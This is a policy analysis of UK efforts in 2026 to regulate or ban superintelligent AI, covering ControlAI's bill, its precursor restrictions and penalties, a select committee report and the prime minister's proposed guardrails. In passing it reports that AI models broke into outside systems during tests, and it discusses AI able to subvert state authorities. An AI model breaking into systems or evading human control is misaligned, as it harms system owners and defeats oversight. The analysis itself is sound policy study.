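Later requests are a better test of the signatories' conviction. Eleven MPs sponsored the shutdown amendment. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter had about three quarters as many signatories as the milder statement had at Westminster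 by May, which suggests that many of the earlier signatures reflected real conviction. Still, only about one in twenty members of the two houses signed the letter.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill on 8 September 2026, a few weeks after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. He told MPs that superintelligent AI would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

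The bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, which the draft published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists as the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The Sanders and Casar bill in the US Congress, which defines superintelligence partly by human cognitive performance, might outlaw a harmless system that was very good at science. The British definition avoids this problem, but nobody can be sure that a system meets it before the system exists.

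The draft therefore also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources.** Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it and why, and report any suspected offence.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants.** Automated AI research would be a crime if AI systems shaped its aims or methods and no person had approved each important stage in advance.

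These restrictions would affect far more than a hypothetical superintelligence. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at hacking too. Deliberately improving a model's hacking ability would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and the draft makes no exception for companies that want to find security flaws so that others can fix them.

An individual who tried to build superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined £1 billion, plus up to £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

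A British ban would not bind developers in the United States or China. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI, told Ahmed that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). A ban would still affect one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but could move the work abroad. The bill would therefore also require the government to seek an international ban.

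### Why the bill had no second reading

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law. The bill then needed a second reading, the first full debate on its principles. Backbenchers' bills normally get only 13 Fridays in a session, and the 20 MPs who win a ballot have priority. When debate ends in the afternoon, the remaining bills can advance only if nobody objects. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows MPs stopping one bill after another by calling out "Object".

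A government can give parliamentary time to a backbencher's bill it supports, but this government said a ban was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 backbenchers' bills for that day but not Sobel's, so MPs did not debate it or vote on it. Sobel may have postponed it, as sponsors often do when they have no prospect of a debate.

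### The select committee and the prime minister

In November the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade joined the calls for legislation, proposing an AI Safety and Security Bill. Its report, summarised by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, identified ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, the government has no statutory power to inspect models, and companies have no general duty to report dangerous incidents or near misses. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but each set its own safety standard and judged whether its models met it.

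The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with the power to pause risky training and block a model's release. The institute would supply evidence, but ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, because they answer to Parliament.

Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July without a general election, told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" he wants countries to agree on: humans should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should benefit the public. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

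| | Sobel's bill | Select committee | Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Ban superintelligence | Control high-risk systems | Keep humans in control of AI |
| Means | Criminal law | A regulator that can stop training or release | An international agreement, with voluntary testing meanwhile |
| Timing | No date for a debate | Next session of Parliament | G20 summit, 27–28 November 2027 |

Burnham hopes to sign a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host. G20 agreements don't bind members, so a compact would not by itself be the binding regulation Labour promised. The G20 also works by consensus, so the compact would need the agreement of Trump, who posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press (2026).

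A law could come sooner than a treaty, but the committee's timetable isn't quick. Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech before late 2027. A bill announced then might pass in 2028, about a year before the deadline for the next general election and four years after Labour made the promise.

### Campaign or events

ControlAI can fairly claim credit for Sobel's bill and the shutdown amendment, since it helped write both. The September letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's year leading the G20 to seek an international agreement, and in November he said he would. But he sought an agreement on human control rather than a ban, and his government rejected the shutdown power.

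Events seem to explain more of the change in the government's tone. In September a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and MPs questioned Burnham about this. In late November hackers disrupted the department that pays benefits and pensions, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the national cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Burnham said his warning drew on advice from the AI Security Institute and on talks with the heads of AI companies. The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

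American politicians moved in the same direction in the same months, proposing a kill switch and a ban. ControlAI had done much less in the United States, though it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices. This also suggests the break-ins and warnings from inside the industry mattered more than the briefings.

The campaign's main effect may have been to prepare Parliament for those events. When the break-ins became news, more than 100 legislators had already taken a public position on superintelligence, and one of them had a finished bill to introduce. On Kingdon's account of policy windows, a group so well prepared should have an advantage. But the select committee has since given ministers another plan, which would regulate powerful AI without banning it. The government may not legislate, but that plan is much closer than the bill to what Labour promised in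 2024.
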